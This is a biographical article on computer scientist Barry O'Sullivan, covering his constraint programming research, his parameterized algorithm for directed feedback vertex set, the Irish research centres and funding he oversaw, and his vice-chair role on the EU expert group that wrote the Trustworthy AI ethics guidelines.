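# Barry O'Sullivan: a career from constraint programming to European AI policy

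## Education and research in constraint programming

Barry O'Sullivan is a professor of computer science at University College Cork (UCC) in Ireland. He holds its chair of constraint programming, a branch of artificial intelligence used for timetabling, scheduling and similar allocation problems. He helped found Insight, an Irish research centre for data analytics, was president of the European Association for Artificial Intelligence from 2018 to 2020, and was a vice chair of the expert group that wrote the EU's ethics guidelines for AI.

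According to his 2023 CV, O'Sullivan took a first-class degree in production management at the University of Limerick (1990–1994) and a doctorate in computer science at UCC (1995–1999) under James Bowen. From 1999 to 2001 he was chief executive of Suntas Technologies, a start-up in design automation (software that does part of an engineer's design work). He returned to UCC as a lecturer in 2001, and became a senior lecturer in 2004 and a full professor in 2010. His early publications were also about design. According to his 2013 CV, they include the book *Constraint-Aided Conceptual Design* (December 2001) and an article from the Suntas years on capturing design practices and concerns about electromagnetic interference. He did most of the research described below at the Cork Constraint Computation Centre (4C) and, after 2013, at Insight.

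### How a constraint solver works

In constraint programming, the user describes a problem and a general program solves it. The description consists of variables, the values each may take, and the rules (constraints) that a solution must satisfy.

Suppose three lectures, X, Y and Z, must be assigned to time slots 1, 2 and 3, with X before Y and Y before Z. Without these rules there are 27 possible timetables, which a naive program would check one by one. A constraint solver starts by removing values that a single rule excludes, a step known as propagation. The rule "X before Y" excludes slot 3 for X, since nothing comes after it, and slot 1 for Y. The rule "Y before Z" then excludes slot 3 for Y, so Y must take slot 2 and Z must take slot 3. The solver then returns to the first rule, which leaves only slot 1 for X. It has found the answer, X=1, Y=2, Z=3, without guessing.

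With a fourth slot, propagation stops early, leaving 1 or 2 for X, 2 or 3 for Y, and 3 or 4 for Z. Each of these values belongs to some valid timetable, so propagation can't remove any more and the solver has to search. It might set X to 2 and propagate again, which gives Y=3 and Z=4. If that guess had led to a dead end, the solver would have gone back and tried X=1.

A solver also uses search to show that a problem has no solution. Suppose the three lectures share students, so no two may overlap, and the department has only two slots. Any two of the lectures fit, so no single rule excludes anything. The solver must try X in slot 1, which forces Y and Z to clash in slot 2, and then fail in the same way with X in slot 2. Large problems involve many more such guesses, and their order can decide whether the solver takes seconds or days. In 2006, O'Sullivan and his doctoral student Tudor Hulubei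 published a study of how that order affects "heavy-tailed" behaviour, where a few runs take vastly longer than the rest.

### Solvers for people who are not experts

A constraint solver searches for solutions, but a person must first define the variables and rules. Much of O'Sullivan's research is about helping people who cannot do that well. In *Biography*, he describes his 2006–2010 award from Science Foundation Ireland (SFI), the state research funder, as work on using AI techniques to make optimisation technology more usable. He led the project with Eugene Freuder. The award is listed as €3.4 million in total in his 2013 CV and as €4.3 million in his University College Cork profile.

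One line of this work is constraint acquisition, in which a program learns constraints from examples. In *Constraint acquisition*, Bessiere, Koriche and colleagues (2017), with O'Sullivan as fourth author, observe that the expertise needed for modelling is a bottleneck to wider use of constraint programming. A person who cannot write the constraints for a timetable can often still judge whether a given timetable is acceptable, and the paper's system, CONACQ, learns the constraints from such judgements.

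In the lecture example, the program begins with six candidate rules, one for each way of putting one lecture before another. The user marks the timetable X=1, Y=2, Z=3 as a solution. Any candidate that this timetable breaks cannot be a real rule, so the program discards "Y before X", "Z before Y" and "Z before X". Next the user marks X=2, Y=1, Z=3 as a non-solution. This timetable must break a real rule, and the only remaining candidate it breaks is "X before Y", so the program has learned that rule for certain. Another non-solution, X=1, Y=3, Z=2, establishes "Y before Z" in the same way, and the last candidate, "X before Z", follows from the other two.

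The version space is the set of possible rulebooks that agree with all the verdicts so far. It is usually far too large to write out. *Constraint acquisition* describes how CONACQ stores it compactly as a logical formula made of clauses. An example marked as a solution adds clauses of the form "this candidate is not a rule", and one marked as a non-solution adds a clause of the form "at least one of these candidates is a rule".

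Some examples are much more informative than others. If the user had offered X=3, Y=2, Z=1 as the non-solution, it would have broken all three remaining candidates, and the program could have inferred only that at least one of them holds. It therefore helps to let the program choose the examples. In the passive version of CONACQ the user supplies a pool of examples, while in the active version the program generates an example and the user judges whether it is acceptable. Bessiere, Coletta and colleagues, again including O'Sullivan, had already found in *Query-Driven Constraint Acquisition* (2007) that active selection significantly reduces the number of examples needed.

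The program can learn only rules that are on its list of candidates, and in the simple scheme above, one mistaken "yes" from the user permanently removes a true rule. Sixteen years after the work on queries, Bessiere, Carbonnel and Dries (2023) still described modelling as a major bottleneck in the use of constraint programming, and listed the first CONACQ among the systems built to address it. O'Sullivan's first grant for constraint acquisition, of €5,700, began in April 2001.

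A second line of work concerns what to tell a user when no solution exists. A useful explanation identifies a group of conflicting requirements where dropping any one would resolve that conflict. For example, somebody might want to add a fourth lecture in slot 2 to the earlier problem of three lectures in two slots. A program can test the requirements by leaving out one at a time. The problem remains impossible without the request for the fourth lecture, so the program discards that request. A timetable becomes possible without the rule that X and Y must not overlap, so that rule belongs in the explanation, as do the other two rules against overlaps. The user then knows that the choice is between letting two of the three lectures overlap and finding another slot.

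The main difficulty is speed, because each test means solving a problem again while the user waits, and a large problem can contain many separate clashes. O'Sullivan wrote about explanation in product configuration with Albert Haag and Ulrich Junker in 2007. Alexandre Papadopoulos completed a doctorate on explanations for interactive constraint systems at UCC in 2011.

### The directed feedback vertex set problem

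The work behind O'Sullivan's 2020 Nerode Prize is in theoretical computer science and concerns directed graphs, which are sets of points (vertices) joined by arrows. The problem is to decide whether deleting at most k vertices can leave a graph with no directed cycle, which is a route along the arrows that returns to its start. A set of vertices whose deletion removes every directed cycle is called a directed feedback vertex set.

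A small example graph has four vertices and two cycles, a→b→c→a and c→d→c. Deleting c breaks both cycles, so the answer for k=1 is yes. Deleting any other vertex breaks only one. In an operating system, the vertices might be processes and the arrows might mean "is waiting for". A cycle is then a deadlock, and the problem is to clear every deadlock by aborting as few processes as possible.

The directed feedback vertex set problem is among the first 21 that Richard Karp identified as NP-complete, and no one knows an algorithm for such problems whose running time is polynomial in the size of every input. Checking every set of k vertices soon becomes impractical, since a graph with 1,000 vertices has more than eight trillion sets of five. It was unknown whether the problem is fixed-parameter tractable, meaning that the solving time may grow very quickly with k but grows only polynomially with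 the size of the graph. Igor Razgon and O'Sullivan proved that it is in *Directed Feedback Vertex Set is Fixed-Parameter Tractable* (July 2007), with a running time of 8^k · k! times a polynomial in the number of vertices, n. They then published the result with Jianer Chen, Yang Liu and Songjian Lu in the *Journal of the ACM* as *A fixed-parameter algorithm for the directed feedback vertex set problem* (2008), where the bound is 4^k · k! times a polynomial in n.

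The algorithm uses iterative compression. It builds up the graph one vertex at a time and maintains a valid deletion set. Take the toy graph in the order c, d, a, b, with k=1. Adding d closes the cycle c→d→c, so the algorithm puts d in the deletion set. Vertex a closes no cycle. Vertex b closes a→b→c→a, which deleting d does not break, so the algorithm puts b in the set as well. The set {d, b} is valid but one vertex too large, so the algorithm has to compress it to a single vertex or prove that it cannot.

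It begins by guessing which members of the oversized set also belong to the smaller one. A set of k+1 vertices has 2^(k+1) subsets, which gives a factor of about 2^k. In the example, keeping d uses up the whole budget and leaves the long cycle, while keeping b leaves the short one. The remaining guess is that neither stays, in which case the solution must come from a and c.

A graph without cycles can always be laid out in a line with every arrow pointing forwards. If a solution exists, then after the deletion b and d are both on such a line, one ahead of the other. Their order isn't known in advance, so the algorithm then tries every order of the old vertices. There are at most (k+1)! orders, which explains the factorial.

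Once the order is fixed, say d and then b, only a cutting problem remains. A cycle cannot only move forward in the order, so it must contain a path from one of the old vertices to itself or to an earlier one. Here those paths are d→c→d, b→c→a→b and b→c→d. The algorithm looks for at most k other vertices whose removal breaks all of these paths, and in this example removing c is enough.

Finding such a cut adds a factor of 4^k to the running time. Marx (2013), in *Important separators and parameterized algorithms*, derives this factor with a short counting argument, stated for cuts made of directed edges. Only cuts that lie as far from the starting point as possible for their size need to be considered. To list them, the search picks an edge leading out of the region already reached and branches on whether to cut it. Cutting the edge lowers the remaining budget, k, by one and lowers λ, the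 size of the smallest possible cut, by at most one. Keeping the edge leaves k unchanged and raises λ. In both cases 2k−λ falls by at least one, so the search goes at most 2k levels deep. Each step has two branches, so the search produces at most 2^(2k), or 4^k, cuts.

The product of the three factors is the 8^k · k! bound in the 2007 preprint. A tighter count removes the factor of 2^k. If j of the old vertices stay in the solution, only k+1−j are left to order and only k−j deletions are left for the cut. Summing over all cases then gives at most a constant times 4^k · (k+1)!, which is the 2008 bound up to a polynomial factor. For k=5, 4^k · k! is 122,880, and for k=10 it is 3.8 trillion, so "tractable" here describes how the running time grows with the graph and doesn't mean that the program will be fast.

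Lokshtanov, Ramanujan and Saurabh (2016), in *A Linear Time Parameterized Algorithm for Directed Feedback Vertex Set*, wrote that researchers had considered this problem the most important open one in parameterized complexity, the field that studies such algorithms. The European Association for Theoretical Computer Science (EATCS) and a conference on parameterized computation awarded the prize to two papers, so O'Sullivan shares it with five other people. The first was Dániel Marx's 2006 article, which introduced the "important separators" behind the counting argument. The second was the five-author paper, which EATCS (2020) described in its citation as solving "one of the most important and long-standing open problems of the field".

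O'Sullivan's university, University College Cork, claimed more for the paper than the prize committee did. In its announcement of the award, *UCC Professor Barry O'Sullivan Wins top CS Nerode Prize*, the university presents the paper as an answer to whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. That question is P versus NP, which the algorithm does not address. O'Sullivan says in the same announcement that the work closed the most famous open problem in parameterized complexity, which is close to what Lokshtanov and his co-authors wrote.

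Later researchers improved the bound but kept the factorial. Lokshtanov, Ramanujan and Saurabh made the running time linear in the size of the graph, at k! · 4^k · k^5 · (n+m), where m is the number of arrows. Xiong and Xiao (2024), in *A Simplified Parameterized Algorithm for Directed Feedback Vertex Set*, reduced the 4^k to a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed exponential. They guess only the last vertex of the ordering, choose its cut, and then drop every old vertex that no longer lies on a cycle, which avoids trying many of the orderings.

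There has been more progress on planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing arrows. Lokshtanov, Saurabh and Xue (2026), in *Single-Exponential Algorithms for Directed Feedback Vertex Set on Planar Digraphs*, removed the factorial with a randomized algorithm that takes about 4.24^k times a polynomial. At k=10 that factor is 1.9 million, against the 3.8 trillion above. Their method relies on vertices whose incoming arrows are all next to each other in the drawing. If a solution uses only such vertices, a known polynomial-time method finds it, so the algorithm only has to guess the others. Sheng and Xiao (2026), in *A Polynomial Kernel for Planar Directed Feedback Vertex Set*, showed that a program can shrink any planar instance to an equivalent one whose size depends only on k, though the bound they prove is on the order of k^66 · log² k. In September 2026, both groups described the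 corresponding question for general graphs as open.

The 2008 algorithm is still used as a component. *Conflict-Free Cuts* (November 2026) uses it within a larger algorithm to produce the deletion set that a later stage needs.

### From the lab to companies

In his applied work, O'Sullivan returns to allocation problems such as the combinatorial auction, in which suppliers may bid on bundles as well as single items. A haulier who would otherwise drive back empty can offer both directions of a route for less than the two would cost separately. The buyer then has to find the cheapest set of bids that covers every route, and thirty bids already allow more than a billion combinations. Alan Holland completed a doctorate at UCC in 2005 on managing risk in such auctions. Enterprise Ireland, the state agency for Irish business, then provided €83,400 for a proof of concept and more than €400,000 for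 a project on procurement auctions.

In his 2013 CV, O'Sullivan reported two start-ups, both incorporated in 2009–2010 to commercialise research from 4C. A US multinational had bought one in 2012, and the other had raised venture capital the same year. Ten years later he named two spin-outs from his lab, ThinkSmart and Keelvar. Cisco had acquired ThinkSmart, and O'Sullivan valued Keelvar, the company associated with the auction work, at €100 million.

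Timetabling is the most direct use of the method. O'Sullivan lists a win in the 2007 International Timetabling Competition, in a track where students have already chosen their courses and the timetable has to fit their choices. He and three colleagues later published an approach to the same problem that combines constraint programming with local search, which repairs a complete but faulty timetable through small changes. SFI provided €189,310 between 2011 and 2014 for a timetabling project for the Health Service Executive, which runs Ireland's public health service.

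O'Sullivan returned to health care in 2019, when SFI gave €285,374 for a system to reduce hospital waiting lists and make better use of capacity. His most recent company, Stimul.ai, has the same purpose. The SFI Centre for Research Training in AI's *The Team* page lists him as the company's co-founder and chief AI officer. His CV describes the intended effect of the company's tools on waiting lists, which is not evidence that they shorten them.

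A good part of his published work is still on scheduling. University College Cork's profile lists two papers with A. Missaoui for 2026. One deals with energy-efficient scheduling in a factory where each job must pass from the first stage to the second without a pause. The other uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and reward, to schedule parallel machines when finishing a job early or late costs money. In a 2025 article, he, R. Babazadeh and C. Ozturk weigh the business, environmental and social effects of supply chain disruptions.

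Other recent papers are further from constraint programming. One from February 2026 uses reinforcement learning to forecast which terrorist groups will collaborate. Another, from July, is again about explanations, and chooses which of a model's input features to use based on a scale of how understandable they are. He has also been founding editor-in-chief of the journal *ACM AI Letters* since July 2025.

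## Research centres, professional associations and honours

### From 4C to Insight

4C opened in October 2001, the year O'Sullivan returned to UCC. Eugene Freuder had won an SFI award and moved his laboratory from the University of New Hampshire to Cork. According to *Cork Constraint Computation Centre* (2002), the laboratory merged there with the research group of James Bowen, who had supervised O'Sullivan's doctorate.

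O'Sullivan became associate director of 4C in 2005 and director on 1 June 2011, when Freuder retired. By then the centre had about 50 academics, staff and students and had won nearly €30 million in research funding, according to University College Cork's *New Director for UCC Cork Constraint Computation Centre* (2011). The university also credited 4C with helping to attract three corporate laboratories to Ireland. Freuder said in the same announcement that O'Sullivan had "played a key role in building 4C from the start".

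Two years later a national centre, Insight, took over from 4C in Cork. Five existing research centres agreed to work under one name across University College Cork, University College Dublin, Dublin City University and the university in Galway. SFI and Irish companies funded the new centre with €88 million. Irish Tech News' *Inaugural Artificial Intelligence grant for Irish Data Science Centre* gives the same figure and describes Insight as the largest SFI centre, with more than 350 researchers.

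O'Sullivan calls Insight's €88 million the largest non-capital grant in the Irish state's history at that time, but the sum includes money from companies. University College Cork lists an SFI award of €44.5 million for Insight's first six years, about half the total.

O'Sullivan was the founding director of Insight at UCC, a title that news reports sometimes shorten to "director of Insight". The other universities had their own directors, and the centre as a whole had a chief executive, a post that Oliver Daniels held in 2016 and Noel O'Connor held by 2022.

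### Running a shared centre

In a centre like Insight, the state pays for a core of researchers and administrators at several universities for a fixed term. Companies contribute to individual projects, and SFI adds its own money. PepsiCo, for example, put €100,000 into a two-year project in Cork from December 2015, and SFI added €70,893. For a larger project, the United Technologies Research Centre paid €500,000 and SFI paid €660,781. When the term ends, the centre has to apply for funding again.

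O'Sullivan describes developing common structures for financial reporting, human resources and intellectual property, which had to fit each university's existing procedures. Without common structures, a company working with researchers at two universities would have had to deal with two sets of rules. In Cork, SFI's money paid for an intellectual property manager, staff to manage EU grants, and €250,000 of education and outreach over six years.

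He also headed UCC's School of Computer Science from 2012 to 2015. By his account, only about 60% of its first-year students reached second year when he took over, which he linked to recent growth in undergraduate numbers. He reduced the intake to the main degree and offset this with a new master's programme in data science, a joint programme in computing and psychology, and more doctoral students, many of them at Insight. He reports that progression to second year then rose above 90%, and that the smaller intake produced the school's largest graduating class in over a decade.

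Insight's second phase of funding began in July 2019. O'Sullivan wrote the research strategy for the application and brought in the University of Limerick. In one part of his 2023 CV, he values this phase at €150 million, including €100 million from the state and industry, but he lists only the €100 million among his grants. By 2023 he put Insight's size at about 500 researchers and staff.

### Rinn AI, the successor to Insight

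The main Cork grants for Insight's second phase ended in December 2025. In July, O'Connor (2026) announced in *Rinn AI* that Insight had completed its funded research programme and that a new centre, also called Rinn AI, would build on it. The new centre also succeeds ADAPT, a national centre for AI and digital content. The funder, now called Research Ireland, uses "Rinn", the Irish word for a headland, as the name for a network of seven new centres that started work on 1 July 2026.

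O'Sullivan leads Rinn AI at UCC, with Ken Brown as co-lead, according to University College Cork's *UCC anchors new frontier research network 'Rinn', leading key centres* (2026). O'Connor, of Dublin City University, directs the whole centre. Its 33 research themes range from the foundations of AI to health, democratic governance, and society and culture. Engineers Ireland reports that the centre intends to bring the arts, humanities and social sciences into technical development.

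The new centre has €121.7 million, the largest share of the €460 million that Research Ireland is investing in the network over eight years. That is about €15 million a year, roughly twice the yearly value of SFI's first award to Insight. But the money has to cover more, because Rinn AI replaces two centres and, by O'Connor's count, involves 15 institutions and more than 288 senior researchers. At the launch, he also forecast an economic impact of over €2 billion, more than 6,000 jobs and 25 new companies, compared with the two companies 4C produced in its first ten years.

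Insight had to bid for the new funding in an open competition that Research Ireland ran with international reviewers. Amber, a materials research centre at Trinity College Dublin, lost its bid. A union feared for up to 150 research jobs there, according to The Irish Times' *Union fears for up to 150 research jobs at Trinity College Dublin* (2026).

Research Ireland expects the seven centres to bring in another €500 million from companies and other sources. But Times Higher Education reports in *Ireland invests €460m in new industry-focused research centres* that more than 2,000 academics and researchers have signed an open letter opposing parts of the funder's wider strategy, including its focus on research with commercial uses.

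### Doctoral training and manufacturing

O'Sullivan is also the founding director of the SFI Centre for Research Training in AI, which trains doctoral students. In March 2019 the government announced over €100 million for six such centres, with places for 700 postgraduates in digital and data skills, according to Trinity College Dublin's *€100 million investment announced for 6 new SFI Research & Training Centres* (2019). The AI centre received over €14 million from SFI and another €3.3 million from industry and the universities, according to Dublin City University's *CRT—Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

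CRT in AI planned to train more than 120 doctoral students in four yearly groups of 30. UCC runs the centre with Dublin City University, Trinity College Dublin and the universities in Galway and Limerick, and almost 60 academics supervise the students, according to CRT in AI's *SFI Centre for Research Training in Artificial Intelligence 21.22* (2022). Doctoral students in computer science often work mainly with one supervisor, but each year's students at the centre also train as a group, although they belong to different universities. They meet for week-long courses in subjects such as machine learning, language processing and computer vision. CRT in AI also describes a mock thesis defence in which researchers play the examiners.

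Companies can join the centre through membership agreements. Keelvar, the auction spin-out from O'Sullivan's lab, signed one worth €27,950, and the consultancy Accenture signed one worth €41,925. O'Sullivan says he made gender balance a priority. In 2023 he reported an even split between women and men on the centre's executive and said the centre was on track to reach its target of at least 40% women and 40% men among both students and supervisors.

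The centre recruited beyond its original four groups, advertising more than 30 further places for autumn 2023, and by 2025 it had filled all its positions. The OECD's *Research Ireland Centres for Research Training (CRT)* (2025) reports that 78 doctoral students had been trained "so far", but it isn't clear whether this means graduates or everyone who had enrolled. If it means graduates, the centre was not far behind its plan, because only the first three groups, about 90 people, had reached the end of their four years of funding by then.

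The centre's main grants in Cork were due to end on 30 September 2026. Students who started in autumn 2023 would need support until 2027 if they have four years of funding, as earlier groups did. In April 2026, Research Ireland (2026) expected to relaunch the national training programme at the end of the year but did not name the centres that would take part. Rinn AI has begun to train doctoral students in a similar way. *Funded PhDs*, from the Dublin medical university RCSI, advertised two places in Rinn AI's group-based programme for September 2026.

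O'Sullivan had a smaller part in Confirm, a centre for smart manufacturing at the University of Limerick. He was one of the founding applicants, helped its director, Conor McCarthy, write the proposal, and joined its management committee. In 2023 he reported that Confirm had secured €45 million and worked with more than 100 companies. His main Confirm grants at UCC ended in September 2023.

He has taught a wider audience through Elements of AI, a free online course from the company Reaktor and the University of Helsinki. He and Derek Bridge, also of UCC, have led the Irish version since October 2020. They aim to reach 50,000 people in Ireland, at least 20,000 of them women.

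### How much research money?

O'Sullivan's university profile credits him with "winning and overseeing over €400m" in research funding. This figure is the total for projects he has taken part in, and he has controlled much less. In 2023 he put the total at about €300 million and his own part at about €50 million, which paid for work at Cork such as researchers' salaries and doctoral students' costs. UCC had received roughly another €15 million for overheads.

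Seven entries in his 2023 CV account for most of the money:

| Award | Total | O'Sullivan's part |
|---|---:|---:|
| Insight, second phase | €100 million | €15 million |
| Insight, first phase | €88 million | €16.5 million |
| Confirm | €48 million | €3.96 million |
| Group of EU research projects, 2019–2020 | €45 million | €1.6 million |
| AI4EU, a European platform for sharing AI tools | €20 million | €0.55 million |
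| Centre for Research Training in AI | €18 million | €3.5 million |
| AI4Europe, a later project for the same platform | €9 million | €0.98 million |

The awards in the table total €328 million, so his figure of about €300 million is not exaggerated. His share of these seven awards is about €42 million, or 13%. The total is a poor measure of one person's work because every partner in a project can count the whole award. AI4EU, for example, was a €20 million project with 80 partners, and it would add up to €1.6 billion if each of them listed the full amount on their CV.

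Royal Irish Academy's *Barry O'Sullivan* gives an earlier figure for his involvement of over €140 million, of which about €25 million directly supported his research at UCC. The current profile doesn't give this breakdown. Rinn AI could explain most of the increase since 2023, because adding its €121.7 million to the earlier €300 million gives just over €400 million.

Adding up the grants in the profile would not give a reliable total, because the list includes SFI's whole €44.5 million award for Insight as well as smaller budgets under the same grant number. One entry, for €2.8 million, is titled "Duplicate".

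### Professional associations

O'Sullivan took over two professional associations in 2007, both of which he says were in trouble. One was the Association for Constraint Programming, the international society for his research field, which runs the field's main annual conference. He had sat on its executive committee since 2005. He writes that members were unhappy with how the association was run and had begun to leave. He and the committee drew up a new constitution and bylaws, which a general assembly accepted unanimously.

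He remained president until 2012. The association gave him its Distinguished Service Award in 2014 and described him in the citation as its longest-serving president. This supports his claim of long service, but the details of the crisis and recovery come from his own account. He also says that the conference rose to the top grade in a ranking of computer science conferences during this period.

O'Sullivan chaired the Artificial Intelligence Association of Ireland until 2016. The association was short of money, and because membership is free, it could not rely on subscriptions. He says he turned to conferences and company sponsorship, and left the association in the strongest financial position of its almost 30-year history.

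The Irish association belongs to the European Association for Artificial Intelligence (EurAI), a federation of national AI societies founded in 1982. EurAI organises the European Conference on AI with one of its member societies and runs an advanced course for researchers. In 2016 Irish Tech News reported that EurAI had more than 4,500 members in over 30 countries.

The national societies that elect EurAI's board and president chose O'Sullivan for the six-member board in 2014. He was its first Irish member. The general assembly in The Hague chose him as deputy president in August 2016, and he served as president from 2018 to 2020.

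When he became deputy president, he said EurAI needed to do more to represent European researchers. He wanted it to take part in the debate about the effects and ethics of AI, and to "engage very directly with European policy-makers". He also thought Europe was missing opportunities for companies to invest in AI laboratories.

O'Sullivan describes a close partnership with the European Commission, which he says he led and developed, as a major legacy of his EurAI presidency. He also reports that profitable conferences and other events significantly improved EurAI's finances. The partnership fits the aims he had set out in 2016, and the timing was favourable because the Commission published its AI strategy in April 2018. Soon afterwards, it made him a vice chair of its High-Level Expert Group on AI. He dealt with the Commission in both roles during his presidency, so it is difficult to separate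 EurAI's influence from his own.

In 2020 he joined the executive council of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society based in the United States whose members around the world elect the council. He began editing *ACM AI Letters* in 2025, ten years after he and Michael Wooldridge of Oxford founded a book series on AI for the publisher Springer.

### Honours

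Several of O'Sullivan's honours reward service as well as research. EurAI made him a fellow in 2012, two years before he joined its board, and cited both his "pioneering work in the field of AI" and his service to the European AI community. It limits fellowships to 3% of the members of its national societies. EurAI also gave him a Distinguished Service Award in 2023, three years after his presidency ended.

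SFI named O'Sullivan its Researcher of the Year in 2016. He was the second Insight director to win the award since the centre opened, according to Irish Tech News. SFI had funded much of his research, so the award is less independent evidence of quality than an honour from a body with no stake in the work. The Royal Irish Academy, the national academy for the sciences and humanities, elected him a member in March 2017. He describes membership as Ireland's highest academic honour.

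In 2022 he became the first AAAI fellow elected from an Irish university, one of ten people chosen worldwide that year. The fellowship recognises "unusual distinction in the profession" and contributions sustained for at least a decade, according to the Insight Centre for Data Analytics' *Insight’s Professor Barry O’Sullivan announced as a Fellow* (2022). Candidates can qualify through technical work or long service to AAAI. The society chose O'Sullivan for his contributions to constraint programming and his leadership in the AI community, according to Silicon Republic's *UCC’s Prof Barry O’Sullivan elected fellow of prestigious global AI body* (2022). He was on AAAI's executive council at the time. In his response he thanked Freuder for mentoring him.

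University College Cork's profile of O'Sullivan lists a paper from July 2026 but no award later than 2023. He has taken up new academic posts since 2023, including a visiting professorship at Northwestern University in Illinois from April 2024.

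## The EU expert group on AI and other European roles

### How the group worked

In April 2018 the European Commission published an AI strategy that aimed to raise investment, prepare for social and economic change, and provide a suitable ethical and legal framework. In June it set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI to help carry out the strategy. O'Sullivan became a vice chair in July and served until the group's mandate ended in 2020. Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former Nokia executive, chaired the group.

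The group had to write ethics guidelines for organisations that develop or use AI, and policy and investment recommendations for the EU institutions and national governments. Neither document would be binding. Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group at the Commission, explains in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the Commission has about 700 expert groups and rarely issues a formal policy statement on their reports. It issued one on the ethics guidelines the day they appeared.

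The Commission chose 52 members from 500 applicants, according to VentureBeat's *European Commission names 52 experts to its AI advisory board*. They came from companies such as Google, IBM and BMW, and from universities, trade unions and consumer organisations. Some members later left and others replaced them, so published counts differ. Breton (2022), then the EU commissioner for the internal market, told the European Parliament that the final 50 members were 23 people from industry, 17 academics, six from civil society and four from public bodies.

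Civil society groups objected to these proportions. Access Now, a digital rights organisation that had a seat in the group, complained in *Laying down the law on AI* of "a majority of business representatives". Industry was the largest bloc but did not have a majority. Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines* gives it 26 of 52 seats even with lobbying associations included, and counts only four experts in ethics. The European Trade Union Confederation got in only because one of its member unions gave up a place, according to EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022). Breton defended the group's make-up by saying that the two documents covered much more than ethics, and that the Commission needed companies of different sizes from different sectors.

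The members of the High-Level Expert Group on AI had six months to draft the guidelines and three more to revise them. They published the *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 18 December 2018 and received more than 500 comments in six weeks. Some readers complained that the draft confused ethics with law and seemed to offer one as a substitute for the other. A small legal task force reviewed the text, and the group made "lawful" a separate condition from "ethical". Other readers asked what to do when two principles conflict, so the group added a section on trade-offs.

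### The Ethics Guidelines

The group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019. The guidelines define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. Robustness covers a system's social setting as well as its engineering, because a well-meant system can still cause harm. The guidelines also give four ethical principles based on fundamental rights: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, meaning that people can understand how a system reaches its decisions.

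From these principles the group derived seven requirements, which the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises:

- Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions, and somebody supervises the system.
- Technical robustness and safety: the system is accurate and secure, with a fallback plan if it fails.
- Privacy and data governance: the organisation protects personal data and controls its quality and who has access to it.
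- Transparency: people know that they are dealing with AI, and can get an explanation of its decisions.
- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to people with disabilities.
- Societal and environmental well-being: the system benefits society, including future generations, and is sustainable.
- Accountability: auditors can examine the system, and people it harms can obtain redress.

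In the guidelines, the principle of respect for human autonomy leads to the requirement of human agency and oversight. The guidelines describe three ways to meet this requirement. Suppose a welfare office uses AI to recommend who should receive a benefit. With a human "in the loop", a caseworker can intervene in every decision. With a human "on the loop", caseworkers monitor the system and step in when something looks wrong. With a human "in command", the office keeps control of the whole activity, including whether to use the system.

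The self-assessment list at the end turns the requirement into questions, and the office evaluates its own answers. In the final version, from July 2020, the office would have to say which kind of oversight it uses, whether it has trained the caseworkers to exercise it, whether somebody can safely stop the system, and what it has done to keep caseworkers from relying too much on the recommendations.

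The group had wanted to test the list before publishing it but ran out of time. It instead proposed a public trial, which ran from June to December 2019, and used the feedback to write the final version.

The term "Trustworthy AI" spread quickly. In May 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, used it in AI principles that 42 countries adopted. Several people had worked on both the guidelines and the OECD principles. Smuha considers the guidelines more concrete and more demanding, for example because they require some systems to be open to audit.

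### Consensus and "ethics washing"

In his 2023 CV, O'Sullivan writes that the group reached agreement "without the need for a single vote", and that even members with completely opposing views were satisfied with the outcome. Smuha's account of the guidelines supports his point about voting. The group's rules called for a vote only if consensus failed, and they allowed any member to publish a dissenting opinion, though nobody did. According to the first page of the guidelines, however, members do not necessarily agree with every statement in them.

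The claim about satisfaction is harder to accept, because several members criticised the result in public. The best known critic is Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz. He and Urs Bergmann, who worked on algorithms at the online retailer Zalando, were responsible for defining "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. After several workshops they proposed four: research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification of people by their faces, and AI systems whose users aren't told they are dealing with AI.

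According to Metzinger, Ala-Pietilä then told him to remove the word "non-negotiable", and industry members threatened to leave if it stayed. The December draft presented the proposed red lines as "critical concerns". The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Tech Companies Shaping the Rules Governing AI* reports that Microsoft, which DigitalEurope represented in the group, praised that choice in its comment on the draft. In *AI at the service of society*, his slides for the European Parliament in March, Metzinger (2019) called the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated".

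The published guidelines do say that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute, and that a system should not go ahead in a given form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. But they let each organisation decide whether its own system falls into that category, and Metzinger did not want organisations to make that decision themselves.

More broadly, he accused companies of "ethics washing", cultivating a debate about ethics to delay or prevent binding law. The group's timetable gave him some support, since Klöver and Fanta report that it suspended its discussion of legislation in November 2018 because it feared the guidelines would be late. Yet in an op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger calls the guidelines a compromise "of which I am not proud" but also the best in the world on the subject.

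Other members defended the work. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DigitalEurope, said it was balanced and that Europe had to avoid misuse without stopping innovation. In *Europe's Quest For Ethics In Artificial Intelligence*, Renda (2019) called the guidelines "extremely ambitious" because organisations would test them in practice. EUobserver later reported that Renda held a Google-funded chair and that another member, the philosopher Luciano Floridi, ran a laboratory with money from Google and Microsoft. Both said the funding had not affected their independence.

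Smuha answers the "ethics washing" charge by arguing that the Commission had asked for voluntary guidelines, that many EU laws already applied to AI, and that the same experts were about to advise on new ones. The Commission's 2021 proposal for a binding law supports her answer, since the guidelines did not replace regulation. This does not address Metzinger's complaint about the red lines.

Smuha also argues that consensus prevented any one interest from imposing its views. But consensus also gave members a reason to take threats to leave seriously, and these came from outside industry as well as from within it. Floridi and the computer scientist Virginia Dignum threatened to withdraw over a section on long-term risks, such as AI that becomes independent of people. The group argued about the subject until the last hour of its last meeting and reduced the section to a footnote.

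### The Policy and Investment Recommendations

According to a speaker profile from the conference Rise of AI, O'Sullivan chaired the working group on investment and policy and ran his own consulting firm, AI Machina, which offered its services to governments and multinationals. Klöver and Fanta name Bonefeld-Dahl and Ursula Pachl, of the European consumer organisation BEUC, as the members jointly responsible for drafting the policy proposals. The record doesn't connect O'Sullivan with particular recommendations.

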